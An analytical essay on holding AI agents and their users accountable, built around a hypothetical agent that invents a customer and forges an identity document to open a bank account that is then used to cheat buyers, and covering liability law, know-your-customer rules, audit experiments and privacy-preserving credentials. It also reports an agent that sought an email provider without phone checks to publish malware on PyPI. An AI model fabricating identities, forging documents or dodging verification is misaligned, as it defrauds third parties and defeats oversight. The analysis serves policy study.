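Some agents will get past identity checks whatever credentials platforms ask for, and someone then has to bear the loss. Suppose Tom sells second-hand bicycles online and needs a bank account for the business. He tells an AI agent to "get the account open" and leaves it to work. The bank's form asks for details that Tom never gave the agent, so the agent invents a customer called Paul Reed and supplies a forged document in that name. The bank's verification vendor passes the application, and the agent gives Tom the login. Over the next month, twenty buyers pay $300 each into the account for bicycles that never arrive. Tom withdraws the $6,000 and stops answering messages.

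Tom owes the buyers their money whatever name is on the account. The false name matters because it hides him from them. The buyers might also try to hold up to four companies responsible: the developer that trained the model, the AI company that sells the agent, the bank and the vendor. The same company often trains the model and sells the agent, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

| Party | What it knew | What it could have done | Could it pay $6,000? |
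|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | He wanted an account, and would have seen the name once he used it | Given the agent his details, or read the application | Perhaps not, if he has spent the money |
| Developer | That its models sometimes invent details, if its tests showed this | Trained the model to stop when a detail is missing | Yes |
| AI company | Its transcript recorded the invention, but probably nobody read it | Made the agent ask Tom before entering any personal detail he had not supplied | Usually |
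| Bank | That Paul Reed had passed the check | Looked for him in official records | Yes |
| Vendor | What the document looked like and how it scored | Spotted the forgery | Depends on its size and its contract with the bank |

In a 1947 case about a drifting barge, US judge Learned Hand proposed a way to compare such precautions. A party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose the AI company's agents fill in 100,000 applications a year and invent a customer in one of every 10,000. At $6,000 each, the ten false accounts cost $60,000, or 60 cents per application. If Tom's time is worth $30 an hour, spending five minutes reading the form costs $2.50, which is more than the harm it would prevent, so by this test he wasn't careless to skip it. A ten-second question about the missing details costs only about 8 cents, so the AI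 company was careless to leave it out.

### Whether the application counts as Tom's

Lin and colleagues base their argument for holding principals responsible on agency law, the rules on when one person's acts bind another. But the main US summary of the rules, the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), describes agency as a relationship between two persons who both consent to it. Under its commentary, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. A court could therefore apply the rules to Tom's agent only by analogy, and the result would depend on which rule it chose.

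- Actual authority covers what an agent reasonably believes the principal wants, including steps incidental to the task. Filling in the form qualifies. Inventing Paul Reed probably doesn't, because Tom had a real name to give and a sensible human assistant would have asked him for it.
- Apparent authority covers what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal did. The bank had never heard of Tom, so it could not have relied on him.
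- Ratification occurs when a principal learns the important facts and accepts the act anyway. Tom would have seen Paul Reed's name on the first statement, and he kept using the account.

Ratification is the most convincing of these, but it would not work against a user who never saw the name. Employers are also liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even when the employees disobey instructions, and a court might extend that rule to AI agents.

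If a court instead treats the agent as a tool, the application is Tom's, much as a letter belongs to the person who typed it. The appeals court in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity took this view of a shopping assistant, though only to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian decision in which the tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. But Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website to speak to customers, so it had more control over what the chatbot said than Tom had over his agent.

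### A false application without a fraudster

Fraud usually requires someone to make a false statement, knowing it is false or not caring whether it is true, and to want another person to rely on it. US criminal law on false statements to banks also requires knowledge. Paul Reed's application was false and the bank relied on it, but Tom did not know this when he gave the instruction. Nobody at the developer or the AI company knew either.

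Agency law doesn't easily fill this gap. If the agent is a tool, its words count as Tom's, but a tool has no knowledge to attribute to him. A court could instead treat the agent like a human assistant and attribute its knowledge to Tom, but it would first have to decide that software can know something in the legal sense. An agent can therefore submit a false application without anyone committing fraud.

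Tom lost his defence once he saw the name and kept taking payments, because he then knew he was using a false identity. He might have had no defence from the start if he had told the agent not to tell him how it got the account. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated people as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Telling the agent to "get the account open" falls well short of that standard on its own.

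Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, and it doesn't require intent. Blycha and colleagues argue that a deployer only has to be able to foresee the kind of harm, not exactly how it comes about. They say deployers ought to know such harm can happen because there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions. This is a good argument against an AI company, which has every reason to follow such reports, but a weaker one against a bicycle seller who has never heard of them.

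The buyers would face another obstacle in suing anyone but Tom, because they lost only money. US courts often refuse to award damages to strangers whose loss from someone's negligence is purely financial. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, covers software and doesn't require proof of carelessness. But it compensates people only for injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it wouldn't cover a payment for a missing bicycle.

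A pending case may clarify what developers owe the public. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks involving its models, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that it misled people about safety. The Hugging Face intrusion came from OpenAI's own test, so a ruling on it might have little bearing on agents that act for a customer such as Tom.

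### What the bank had to check

The US customer identification rule requires only that a bank form a reasonable belief that it knows each customer's true identity, so accepting one invented customer doesn't prove a violation. A regulator would want to know whether the bank had sound procedures and followed them. If the bank had compared Paul Reed's taxpayer number with reliable records, it would probably have found no match. If it relied only on the vendor's assurance that the document was genuine, the regulator would have more to criticise.

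The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation, adopted in 2024, applies from 10 July 2027. It covers banks, payment firms, crypto-asset companies and some other businesses, such as estate agents. These firms must verify customers using either an identity document, supplemented where relevant by independent sources, or an electronic identity that meets an EU standard. They must normally finish these checks before the business relationship begins. A bank may open an account sooner only if safeguards prevent transactions until the checks are complete, which is stricter than the US rule.

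The EU regulation also requires a firm to verify the identity of anyone acting for a customer and to confirm that the person has authority to act. This works for an employee who opens an account for a company, but Tom's agent has no such identity to verify. A bank that noticed the agent would probably have to treat Tom as an applicant using software and check Tom himself.

A firm that outsources checks remains fully liable under the regulation for what the vendor does. It might recover some of its loss from the vendor under their contract, but vendors seldom promise to catch every forgery. Outsiders may occasionally be able to sue a vendor directly. In *Mobley v. Workday*, which Blycha and colleagues also cite, a US court in 2024 allowed a claim to proceed that a company selling AI software to screen job applicants had acted as the employers' agent. The case concerns hiring discrimination,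 so applying it to identity checks would be a considerable step.

None of this gets the buyers their money back. A fine for poor checks goes to the government, and US courts have generally held that private parties cannot sue under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law behind the customer identification rule. These banking rules would not have applied if Tom had wanted an account on a discussion forum or a software registry.

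### What became of the cloud proposal

Tom's agent also needed a computer to run on, and many agents run on rented ones. On 29 January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that companies renting out computing power verify their foreign customers. Executive Order 13984 had required the department to propose a customer identification programme (Justia, 2024). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security compared the proposal to know-your-customer rules in other industries and extended it to foreign resellers. According to the law firm Baker Botts, providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

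The Record reports that cloud companies opposed the idea, citing the cost and arguing that sophisticated attackers would easily fool them with fake identities. Some attackers would, but that is true of every identity check, and a check that skilled attackers can pass may still stop others.

The proposal seems to have stalled before taking effect. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists it as not finalised, based on a copy from March 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for 2026 omits it, and a summary of the department's trade-related agenda for 2026 by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not list it as pending, completed or withdrawn. Neither document covers everything the department does, so these omissions don't prove that it has abandoned the idea. The proposal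 also still has its legal basis, a national emergency first declared in 2015, which the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) renewed.

Commerce issued a different rule in November 2026 that also includes know-your-customer duties. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will give companies from China and certain other countries large amounts of computing power through a data centre. The threshold is roughly equivalent to 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers come from these countries, and treat a refusal to answer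 as a warning sign. Someone who rents one small server to run an agent falls far below the threshold, so this rule would not help anyone find Tom.

### Finding Tom through the AI company

Some AI companies now verify their customers' identities. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes two checks, one for businesses and one for individuals, that the company may require before it grants access to certain products, features or models. A business supplies its legal name, address and, if asked, official documents. An individual photographs an original government-issued ID and may have to take a selfie. Each individual can verify only one account or organisation, which makes it harder for one person to collect many verified accounts. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* adds that the company occasionally asks ordinary users for ID too.

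Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a similar check, which users may face when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks. A contractor, Persona, holds the ID and selfie, and Anthropic can view them when needed, such as to review an appeal. Anthropic says it shares verification data with outsiders only where valid legal process requires it.

These checks can lead to the responsible person even when the platform's own record is false. In Tom's case, the search might go like this:

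1. The buyers complain, and the police ask the bank for Paul Reed's file. The name leads nowhere, but the bank also logged the time of the application and the network address it came from.
2. The address belongs to the AI company, because the agent ran on the company's computers.
3. The police get a court order, and the company searches its transcripts from that time for the name Paul Reed.
4. The transcript leads to Tom's account with the AI company, and to his ID if the company verified him.

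The transcript also shows that the agent invented the name unprompted, which the bank's file could not.

The search can fail at several points. If the agent ran in Tom's own browser, the bank's log may lead the police to his internet provider rather than the AI company. If he used a downloadable model, the company would have no transcript. The company may never have asked for his ID, since OpenAI lets people who fail verification keep the access they already have. If Tom used an app that another business built on OpenAI's models, OpenAI would know the business but perhaps not its users, and the police would have to make another request.

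Even an unreliable second route helps deter misuse. In the earlier example, the platform's records identified the right person half the time, and the chance of a sanction was 5%. Suppose AI companies' records identify the right person in 30% of the cases where the platform's do not. The share of correct identifications rises from 50% to 65%, and the chance of a sanction rises from 5% to 6.5%. For a user who gains $20 through an identity that costs $1, the sanction needed to make misuse unprofitable falls from $380 to about $292. The benefit is smaller if the same human front passes both checks, because both routes then lead to the front.

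AI companies can drop these checks at any time unless a law requires them, and making them compulsory is controversial. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use*, published in November 2026, accepts such duties in narrow cases, such as early access to the most advanced systems, but opposes broader ones. It argues that regulators could not easily separate risky cybersecurity work from routine work, and that governments should first test alternatives such as higher penalties and better-funded enforcement. The first point is persuasive, but the alternatives would do less for Tom's buyers, because a higher penalty doesn't deter someone who can't be found.

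### Making the principal pay

The simplest answer is that Tom should pay. He chose to use an agent, benefited from the account, and could have picked a more careful product. Under strict liability, he would be liable without proof of fault, so it would not matter what he knew about Paul Reed. This would close the gap that fraud law leaves. It would also give users a reason to prefer agents that ask questions, because they would expect to pay for what their agents made up.

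But it would make Tom responsible for a precaution that the AI company could have taken more easily. Users can't easily compare how often different agents invent details, so AI companies might face little pressure to prevent this. A court could make the company share the loss when its transcript shows that the agent acted unprompted.

Blycha and colleagues treat strict liability for those who deploy agents as an open question. They warn that strict liability would discourage people from using agents at all unless there were a practical way to manage and insure the risk. They propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or organisation, with legal limits that software checks when the agent acts. They are promoting that system, so they have an interest in finding existing law inadequate. Drivers and employers already insure against mistakes they can't fully prevent, though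 insurers of AI agents would have much less data for setting prices.

Strict liability also doesn't help the buyers collect the $6,000 if they can't find Tom or if he has spent the money, because it only determines who owes it.

### Registering agents through companies

Tom's agent may have been more than one agent. It could have started three copies of itself, with one filling in the form and another producing the document. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a more complicated case. A user lets Claude improve a slow home internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and consults agents from other developers. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the one that approved the connection.

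Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity connects an AI's action to a human principal, as when the police trace Paul Reed to Tom. "Thick" identity separates AI agents from one another, so that a penalty falls on the one that misbehaved. For thick identity, they define an agent by its stable and coherent goals, because copies of one model can have different goals and copies of different models can have the same goals.

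Thin identity is enough for the buyers, who don't care which copy invented Paul Reed as long as somebody refunds them. Arbel and colleagues think thick identity will matter more as agents work for longer with less supervision. If an agent can advance its goals by secretly causing harm, penalties for its owner may come too late or have too little effect. They want the law to penalise the agent directly, and stress that their proposal doesn't depend on whether AI systems are conscious.

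An agent that owns nothing has nothing to lose, so one proposal is to create the "Algorithmic Corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. Like an ordinary company, it could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The owner would give a digital certificate to an AI manager, which could grant narrower permissions to other agents. An action would legally count as the A-corp's only if it carried the certificate.

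The human owner provides thin identity, and thick identity is supposed to develop over time. Agents need money and computing power to pursue long-term goals, so an AI manager should be careful to share control only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose badly would waste their resources and go out of business. The remaining A-corps would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and would take care to avoid having to pay damages, which would use up resources they need.

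In Tom's case, the agent would have applied in the name of Tom's A-corp and shown its certificate, and the bank could have looked up Tom as the owner. This would be an improvement if the bank insisted on a certificate. If the bank still accepted ordinary human applicants, the agent could have withheld the certificate and invented Paul Reed. The certificate rule might then protect Tom, because he could argue that an application without a certificate was not his A-corp's act. Courts would need a separate rule for harm that an A-corp's agents cause outside the system.

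Limited funds are another difficulty, since an A-corp with $500 can't refund $6,000. Arbel and colleagues would hold owners responsible for harm they could reasonably have prevented, but Tom could argue that he couldn't have prevented it. A minimum deposit or compulsory insurance would help but would exclude small users. An owner might also be a front for someone else.

The incentive theory is plausible for an agent that manages a business for years. It applies less well to one that exists for twenty minutes to open a bank account, because that agent has no long-term use for money. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary adoption to be enough, so the law would have to require A-corps, and legislators would have to decide which agents are important enough to need one.

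### Making the platform pay

The bank is the easiest party to find and the most likely to be able to pay $6,000. It chose the vendor and decided how strict the check should be. The choice of vendor matters a lot because the Homeland Security tests found large differences between document systems. A bank that had to compensate people harmed by its false accounts would have a good reason to buy the better system.

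Britain already has a limited version of this. Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most consumers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sender's and recipient's firms split the cost equally. If Tom and his buyers were in Britain and he never meant to deliver, the bank that accepted Paul Reed would pay half of each refund. But the scheme excludes ordinary disputes with sellers. If Tom had meant to deliver but run out of money, the buyers would probably get nothing, even though his account was in a false name.

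The main objection is that platforms would protect themselves by turning people away. Suppose a bank earns $100 from each honest customer and pays $6,000 for each fraudulent one. It would lose money on average by accepting applicants with more than a 1.6% chance of being fraudulent. Unless it could investigate them cheaply, it would therefore refuse even applicants with a 98% chance of being honest. Many of those refused would have unusual documents or poor cameras. Smaller platforms might stop offering accounts.

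A narrower rule would make a platform pay only if its check fell below a reasonable standard. This is fairer to a bank that a skilled forger or a human front would have fooled even with a reasonable check, and it reduces the incentive to reject honest applicants. But the buyers would bear the loss whenever the bank had met the standard.

The British approach seems better for payments. The bank refunds the victims first, then recovers what it can. It can spread the loss over many customers and, unlike twenty people who have lost $300 each, can afford to pursue Tom through the AI company's records. If the transcript shows that the agent invented Paul Reed unprompted, the bank should also be able to recover part of the money from the AI company. Most forums and software registries should not be treated the same way, because they lack the income to cover such losses and have no legal duty to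 verify identities.

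## Whether identity checks deliver accountability, and what they cost

Rules that require firms to identify their customers work only if firms follow them. To test whether firms do, three political scientists posed as customers and asked for something the rules forbid.

### Companies without a named owner

A shell company has no real business but can still own property and hold a bank account. Most serve lawful purposes, but if nobody has recorded who controls one, an investigator who follows stolen money to it can't trace it any further. International standards require countries to make sure the authorities can find the owner. In practice, this depends on the firms that set up companies, which have to ask their customers for identification.

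For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 email inquiries to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted to reduce their taxes, limit their liability and keep their business confidential, and asked which identity documents the firm would need. The researchers randomly varied how risky the customer appeared. They counted a firm as fully compliant if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, and as partly compliant if it asked for something weaker.

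*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) compares this first round with a repeat of some 5,400 approaches about ten years later. It gives the first-round total as 7,146 approaches instead of 7,466, but this barely affects the percentages.

| Response to the approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
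| Asked for certified photo ID | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Asked for weaker identification | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| Asked for no identification | 8.7% | 10.0% |

Of the firms that replied in the first round, 22% asked for no identification and another 26% asked for less than the standard requires. Some firms that didn't reply may have been avoiding a suspicious customer. To test this, the researchers emailed firms that had never answered, asking only whether they were still in business. More than 90% ignored that email too, so most of the non-replies probably had little to do with risk.

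Firms are supposed to check riskier customers more closely, but many didn't. In the international sample, consultants from countries with little corruption received offers that required no identification in 8.7% of approaches, compared with 8.9% for consultants from very corrupt countries who worked in government procurement. The rate fell to 5.4% for customers whose profile suggested terrorist financing. Reminding firms of the international rule made no clear difference, but mentioning the US tax authority cut such offers by American firms from 11.1% to 7.6%. This suggests that firms respond more to an enforcer they recognise.

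The differences between countries were larger. To get an offer without identification, a customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and eight in rich countries. Allred, Findley and colleagues likewise found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in rich countries were less likely to comply. Among American firms that replied, about 41% asked for no documents. Several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records, and the researchers conclude that regulating them works.

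That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment can't prove it because the researchers randomly assigned emails, not regulations. A country's laws are a poor guide to what its firms do. When Findley, Gullo and colleagues compared countries' scores for financial regulation in 2010 with their firms' compliance, the scores accounted for only 17% of the variation. Many countries tightened their laws in the following decade, yet the second round found no improvement in compliance. The researchers call the comparison between rounds tentative because they approached different firms the second time.

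One popular reform required companies to declare their owners in a public register. The British register accepted declarations without proof, and one entry was for a "Jesus Christ" whose residence was listed as Heaven. In November 2025, Britain began making identity checks compulsory for company directors and owners.

An AI agent could have written all of the consultants' emails, and it can easily send another hundred after ten refusals, when a person might give up. If each approach has an 8.7% chance of producing an offer without identification, and the chances are independent, 25 approaches have a 90% chance of producing at least one. Even at the tax havens' rate, the chance is 64%. A careful firm therefore protects itself but does little to keep anonymous companies out of the market.

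The experiment measured only whether firms asked for documents. The researchers did not submit forged passports or buy any companies, and they could not observe whether the police would have used the documents on file. The experiment therefore shows that firms often record no link to a person, but not how often a recorded link leads to someone being held accountable for misuse.

### South Korea's real-name rule

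South Korea tried identity checks on ordinary online speech. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2* (2023), an unofficial English translation of a 2012 decision, describes the rule. From 2007, large websites had to verify people's identity before letting them post on public message boards. Most sites relied on credit agencies, which compared a name with details such as a resident registration number. In 2009 the government extended the rule to any site with more than 100,000 daily users, and the number of sites covered rose from 37 to 153. Users could still post under a nickname, but the site had to be able to identify them.

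Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, compared posts on two political forums before and after the rule took effect. One forum displayed nicknames and the other already displayed real names. They searched the posts for 34 swear words and 52 slanderous expressions, and used the same months of 2006 as a comparison.

| Share of posts with swear words | 60 days before | 60 days after |
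|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 (no rule) | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 (no rule) | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the nickname forum, the share of posts with swear words fell by more than a quarter, although it had risen over the same months of the previous year. Slanderous expressions also became less common there, but the size of that drop is uncertain because the published percentages don't quite match the published totals. The real-name forum hardly changed. One would expect this pattern if people behaved better because the site could now identify them.

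The results for individual users are harder to explain. Among people who had sworn before the rule, occasional posters became less likely to swear again, but the most frequent posters became more likely to, even though frequent posters as a group accounted for much of the overall improvement. This may be because the individual analysis measured only whether somebody swore again within a month, so a frequent poster who went from twenty swear words to one would count as unchanged. New users may also have been more polite than those who left. Cho and Kim studied only two forums, so neither explanation is certain.

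The regulator's own research was less encouraging, finding that malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, according to the journalism institute Poynter (2012). This doesn't necessarily contradict the forum data, because the two studies measured different things, and a writer can libel somebody without using any listed swear word.

The court unanimously struck the rule down on 23 August 2012. It accepted that reducing abuse was a legitimate aim and that identifying users could help, but gave several reasons why the rule went too far:

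- The police could often trace abusive users through network addresses, and sites could already remove or block harmful posts.
- Somebody who used another person's name and registration number would be as hard to find as before.
- The rule covered everyone who posted on a major site, whatever they wrote, and could discourage lawful criticism.
- Foreigners and overseas Koreans without a registration number could not post at all.
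- Sites had to keep identity records until six months after a post came down, so the records of a post that stayed up could be kept forever.
- Users were moving to foreign sites and to social networks, which the rule did not cover.

The court also noted that the regulator's own research found no significant fall in defamatory posts. That probably mattered a great deal, because restricting millions of people is hard to justify without evidence of a benefit.

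The decision left room for some identity checks on speech. In 2022 the same court upheld checks on message boards run by public bodies, according to CYRILLA's *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions*, a summary in a database of digital-rights law. Asia Business Daily reports that the vote was five to four. Someone who objects to identifying themselves on a government agency's board can still criticise the agency elsewhere, so a narrow rule is easier to defend than one covering most major sites.

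South Korea's experience applies only partly to AI agents. To the extent that the rule worked, it did so by making people think about the consequences before they posted. A user who wants an agent to post fake reviews may think about them too, but this does much less to prevent an agent from misbehaving unprompted. The check would also be weak against an agent, which can type a stolen name and number as easily as an invented one. And the study did not measure whether the rule stopped people from running many accounts, which is one of the main things platforms want from identity checks on agents.

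### Where agents go when a platform turns them away

Strict identity checks can displace users to services with weaker ones, as happened when Korean users moved to foreign sites. The court gave no figures for how many left. AI agents have done the same at least once, when the agent that published malware on PyPI tried several email providers that required a phone number, then signed up with one that did not.

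Payments are the most discussed case. Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that cryptocurrency lets agents avoid the controls that banks provide. A bank identifies its customers, monitors their accounts and can stop a payment. A cryptocurrency address requires only a pair of cryptographic keys, one user can have many addresses, and payments are normally irreversible. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, can also pay someone automatically once a condition is met, so the two parties don't need to know or trust each other.

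Their position paper contains no measurements of how often agents do any of this. It also includes some good counterarguments. Exchanges that convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money often have to identify their customers. Transactions are public, so investigators can follow them. The companies behind major stablecoins can freeze funds. Marino and Juels reply that some exchanges check identities poorly, and that people who spend stablecoins directly may never need an exchange.

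The power to freeze funds matters more than their argument suggests, because x402, the most common payment system built for agents, uses stablecoins. It lets software pay for a web request as part of making it. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) notes that in practice x402 uses USDC, whose issuer can freeze funds. The issuer can do this without knowing the owner's name, much as a marketplace can keep a cheating seller's deposit. But someone has to report the address first, and by then the agent may have spent the money.

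Nobody knows exactly how much agents pay this way. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, Hodge (2026), who works for the blockchain analysis company TRM Labs, counted 198.9 million x402 payments on three blockchains, totaling about $52.7 million, or an average of 26 cents each. He concludes that most of this volume does not come from agents and that much of it isn't commerce. In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also warn against measuring adoption by the number of payments, because an interested party can manufacture payments.

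The uncertainty arises because, as *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* explains, an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as any other USDC transfer authorised in the same way, whoever or whatever sent it. A count based on the form of the transfer is therefore an upper limit. The uncertainty matters less because even the full $52.7 million is tiny for a payment system. Visa handled roughly $16 trillion in its 2024 financial year, or $52.7 million about every two minutes.

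So there is little sign yet of agents moving large sums away from banks. But small sums can be enough to cause harm. The PyPI agent looked for cryptocurrency because it needed a few dollars for a phone number. If it had found any, the payment would have been too small to notice in these totals.

An agent blocked by an identity check may go elsewhere, and how much this weakens the check depends on what it protects. If the check controls access to the place where the harm would happen, an agent that goes elsewhere usually can't do the same harm. Malware on an obscure website would not have reached developers who install their software from PyPI. If the check controls something available from many suppliers, such as an email address, computing power or a small amount of money, the agent can use the supplier with the weakest check. Platforms should therefore put their strictest checks on the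 action they want to prevent.

### What happens to the stored documents

Every platform that collects identity documents has to protect them. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that an attacker had broken into a system that a contractor used for customer support. Discord said the attacker might have seen photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs. Many of these users had sent the photos to challenge a decision about their age.

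Three months earlier, attackers had copied about 72,000 images from Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men they have dated. About 13,000 of these were selfies and identity photographs that users had submitted for verification. Tea said it had kept the old data to meet law-enforcement requirements on preventing cyberbullying. Keeping images partly so that somebody could later be held accountable had therefore harmed users who had done nothing wrong.

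South Korea had a much larger breach in July 2011, while its real-name rule was in force. Attackers stole the details of about 35 million users of two popular services, Nate and Cyworld. The rule was not necessarily to blame, because the company that ran them might have held much of this data anyway. But requiring many sites to keep identity records gives attackers more places to look for them.

After a leak, a face is harder to change than a password, and a passport is slow and expensive to replace. These breaches also help impostors pass identity checks on any other platform that accepts a scan without a liveness check.

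Platforms can greatly reduce the number of documents a breach could expose by deleting them soon after checking them. A platform that verifies a million people a year and keeps every document for five years holds five million. If it deletes each one after 30 days, it holds about 82,000. It can still keep the name, the type of document and the result of the check, which is usually enough for an investigator to start with, but it can't re-examine a document that later turns out to be forged. That trade-off seems worthwhile for most forums and shops. Banks often have no choice, because the law sets how long they must keep their records.

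Deletion rules also have to cover copies of documents held outside the sign-up system. Discord's users had sent their documents to customer support, where a retention rule written for sign-up might not have applied. An appeals process that protects honest users from false rejection can therefore also expose their documents to a leak.

### People who cannot or should not have to identify themselves

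The World Bank estimated in 2021 that about 850 million people had no official proof of identity. Roughly half were children, who need fewer accounts, but that still leaves hundreds of millions of adults. Others have documents that a particular platform doesn't accept, like the foreigners whom the Korean rule kept from posting. Some people with genuine documents fail the face or document check. An agent can't honestly help any of these people, because it has no acceptable document to submit for them.

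Anonymity matters most to people who would be in danger if identified. An employee reporting a crime or a person hiding from a violent partner may need to write anonymously, like the witnesses who use Philadelphia's tip site. The Constitutional Court argued that anonymity also lets people with little power criticise those with more. Cho and Kim found no clear fall in the number of people posting after the Korean rule began. On the nickname forum, average daily posts fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, but posting rose over the following six months, when political events probably had more influence than the rule. These findings are mildly reassuring about participation in general, but the few people with the most to fear could have stopped posting with hardly any effect on the totals.

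A common response to both drawbacks is to scale checks to risk. A reader would need no account, a commenter perhaps an email address, and only a seller handling large sums would need a passport. This would spare most people, but it depends on somebody judging the risk correctly.

Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, tested identity checks at banks, which are supposed to be good at them. They set up shell companies, some suggesting corruption or terrorist financing and others looking harmless, and asked the world's internationally connected banks for accounts. The banks barely distinguished between the risky and harmless companies in how often they replied, offered their services or properly identified the owners. They were also insensitive to how much money the customer offered, so greed doesn't explain the result well. The researchers think banks may simply follow routines.

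This is strong evidence against relying on staff to spot a risky customer from an email, but weaker evidence against scaling checks to what an account can do. A marketplace can program its software to require a document before anyone withdraws more than $1,000, and the software will apply that rule to every customer. The rule is also fairer because nobody has to judge whether someone from Uzbekistan is more suspicious than someone from Sweden.

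A fixed threshold is vulnerable to a Sybil attack, because someone can use an agent to take $1,000 from each of 20 accounts. So the platform still has to know which accounts belong to the same person, though not necessarily who that person is.

### Proving less than a name

Cryptography can let people prove one fact about themselves without revealing their other details. A government can sign a digital credential that a citizen stores on a phone and uses to prove, for example, that they are over 18. In the simpler design, the government scrambles each detail separately before signing the whole set. The owner reveals only their age, and the website checks that it matches the signed version. But the signature is the same each time, so two websites that compare records can tell that they have dealt with the same person. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this by showing that the phone holds a valid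 signature without revealing the signature.

An anonymous proof of age works well for buying wine but does little for accountability, because the platform learns only that some adult is present and cannot find or ban that adult later. If the proofs can't be linked to each other, one adult could also approve a thousand accounts for an agent.

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential to address the problem of one person holding many accounts. The design requires that an issuer give each person only one credential and that the person use it under a different pseudonym on each service. The pseudonym stays the same whenever the person returns to a service, so a ban can last. Pseudonyms on different services are unrelated, so services cannot track someone across them, even by working with the issuer. Friedman and Resnick suggested a similar pseudonym in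 2001, long before AI agents made the problem urgent.

With such a credential, the marketplace could limit each person to $1,000 in total, however many agents they use, without asking for anyone's name. But someone who gets one credential from each of five issuers could exceed that limit. People can also sell or lend their credentials, which brings back the problem of the human front. The lender would risk a permanent ban, but may not care about losing access to a service they never use. A mistaken ban would also be permanent, so the platform would need a good appeals process.

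A personhood credential would not help the buyers who want their $6,000 back from Tom, because it never leads to a name.

A pseudonym that a court can link to a real name would help them. Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank described the basic idea, identity escrow, in 1998. In a modern version, Tom's phone would encrypt his verified name so that only an independent key holder could read it, and prove to the bicycle marketplace that the encrypted name matched his credential. The marketplace would store the encrypted name. If the buyers persuaded a court that Tom had cheated them, the court would order the key holder to reveal it.

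| Method | What the platform learns | Can a ban last? | Can a victim find the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document with selfie | A name and a face | Usually | Yes, through the platform's file |
| Proof of one attribute | One fact, such as being over 18 | No | No |
| Personhood credential | A pseudonym for this service | Yes, if each person has only one | No |
| Pseudonym that a court can open | A pseudonym and a sealed name | Only if each person has just one | Yes, if a court orders it |

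The European Union is building a system that could support some of these methods. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer residents a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. Using it is voluntary. Owners can share selected details instead of a whole document, and services must accept pseudonyms unless the law requires a legal identity. Very large platforms that require users to log in will have to accept the wallet. The credential is tied to a secret key, so a stolen picture of someone's passport would not be enough to impersonate them.

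The wallet's privacy depends on details that are still changing. Cryptographers warned in 2024 that the planned signatures would let websites link a person's visits. One remedy is to give each wallet a batch of single-use credentials. Websites could then no longer link visits by comparing signatures alone, but they could still do so with the issuer's help. The wallet also doesn't help people who can't get the national identity it requires. And the right to use a pseudonym doesn't limit each person to one, so a banned user could return under another unless the platform could recognise them.

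If the wallet works well, platforms may also ask for identification more often, because asking will take almost no effort. A forum that would never have collected passports might add a button that requests a verified name. The regulation is meant to prevent this by requiring services to register what they intend to ask for, but someone still has to refuse or punish excessive requests.

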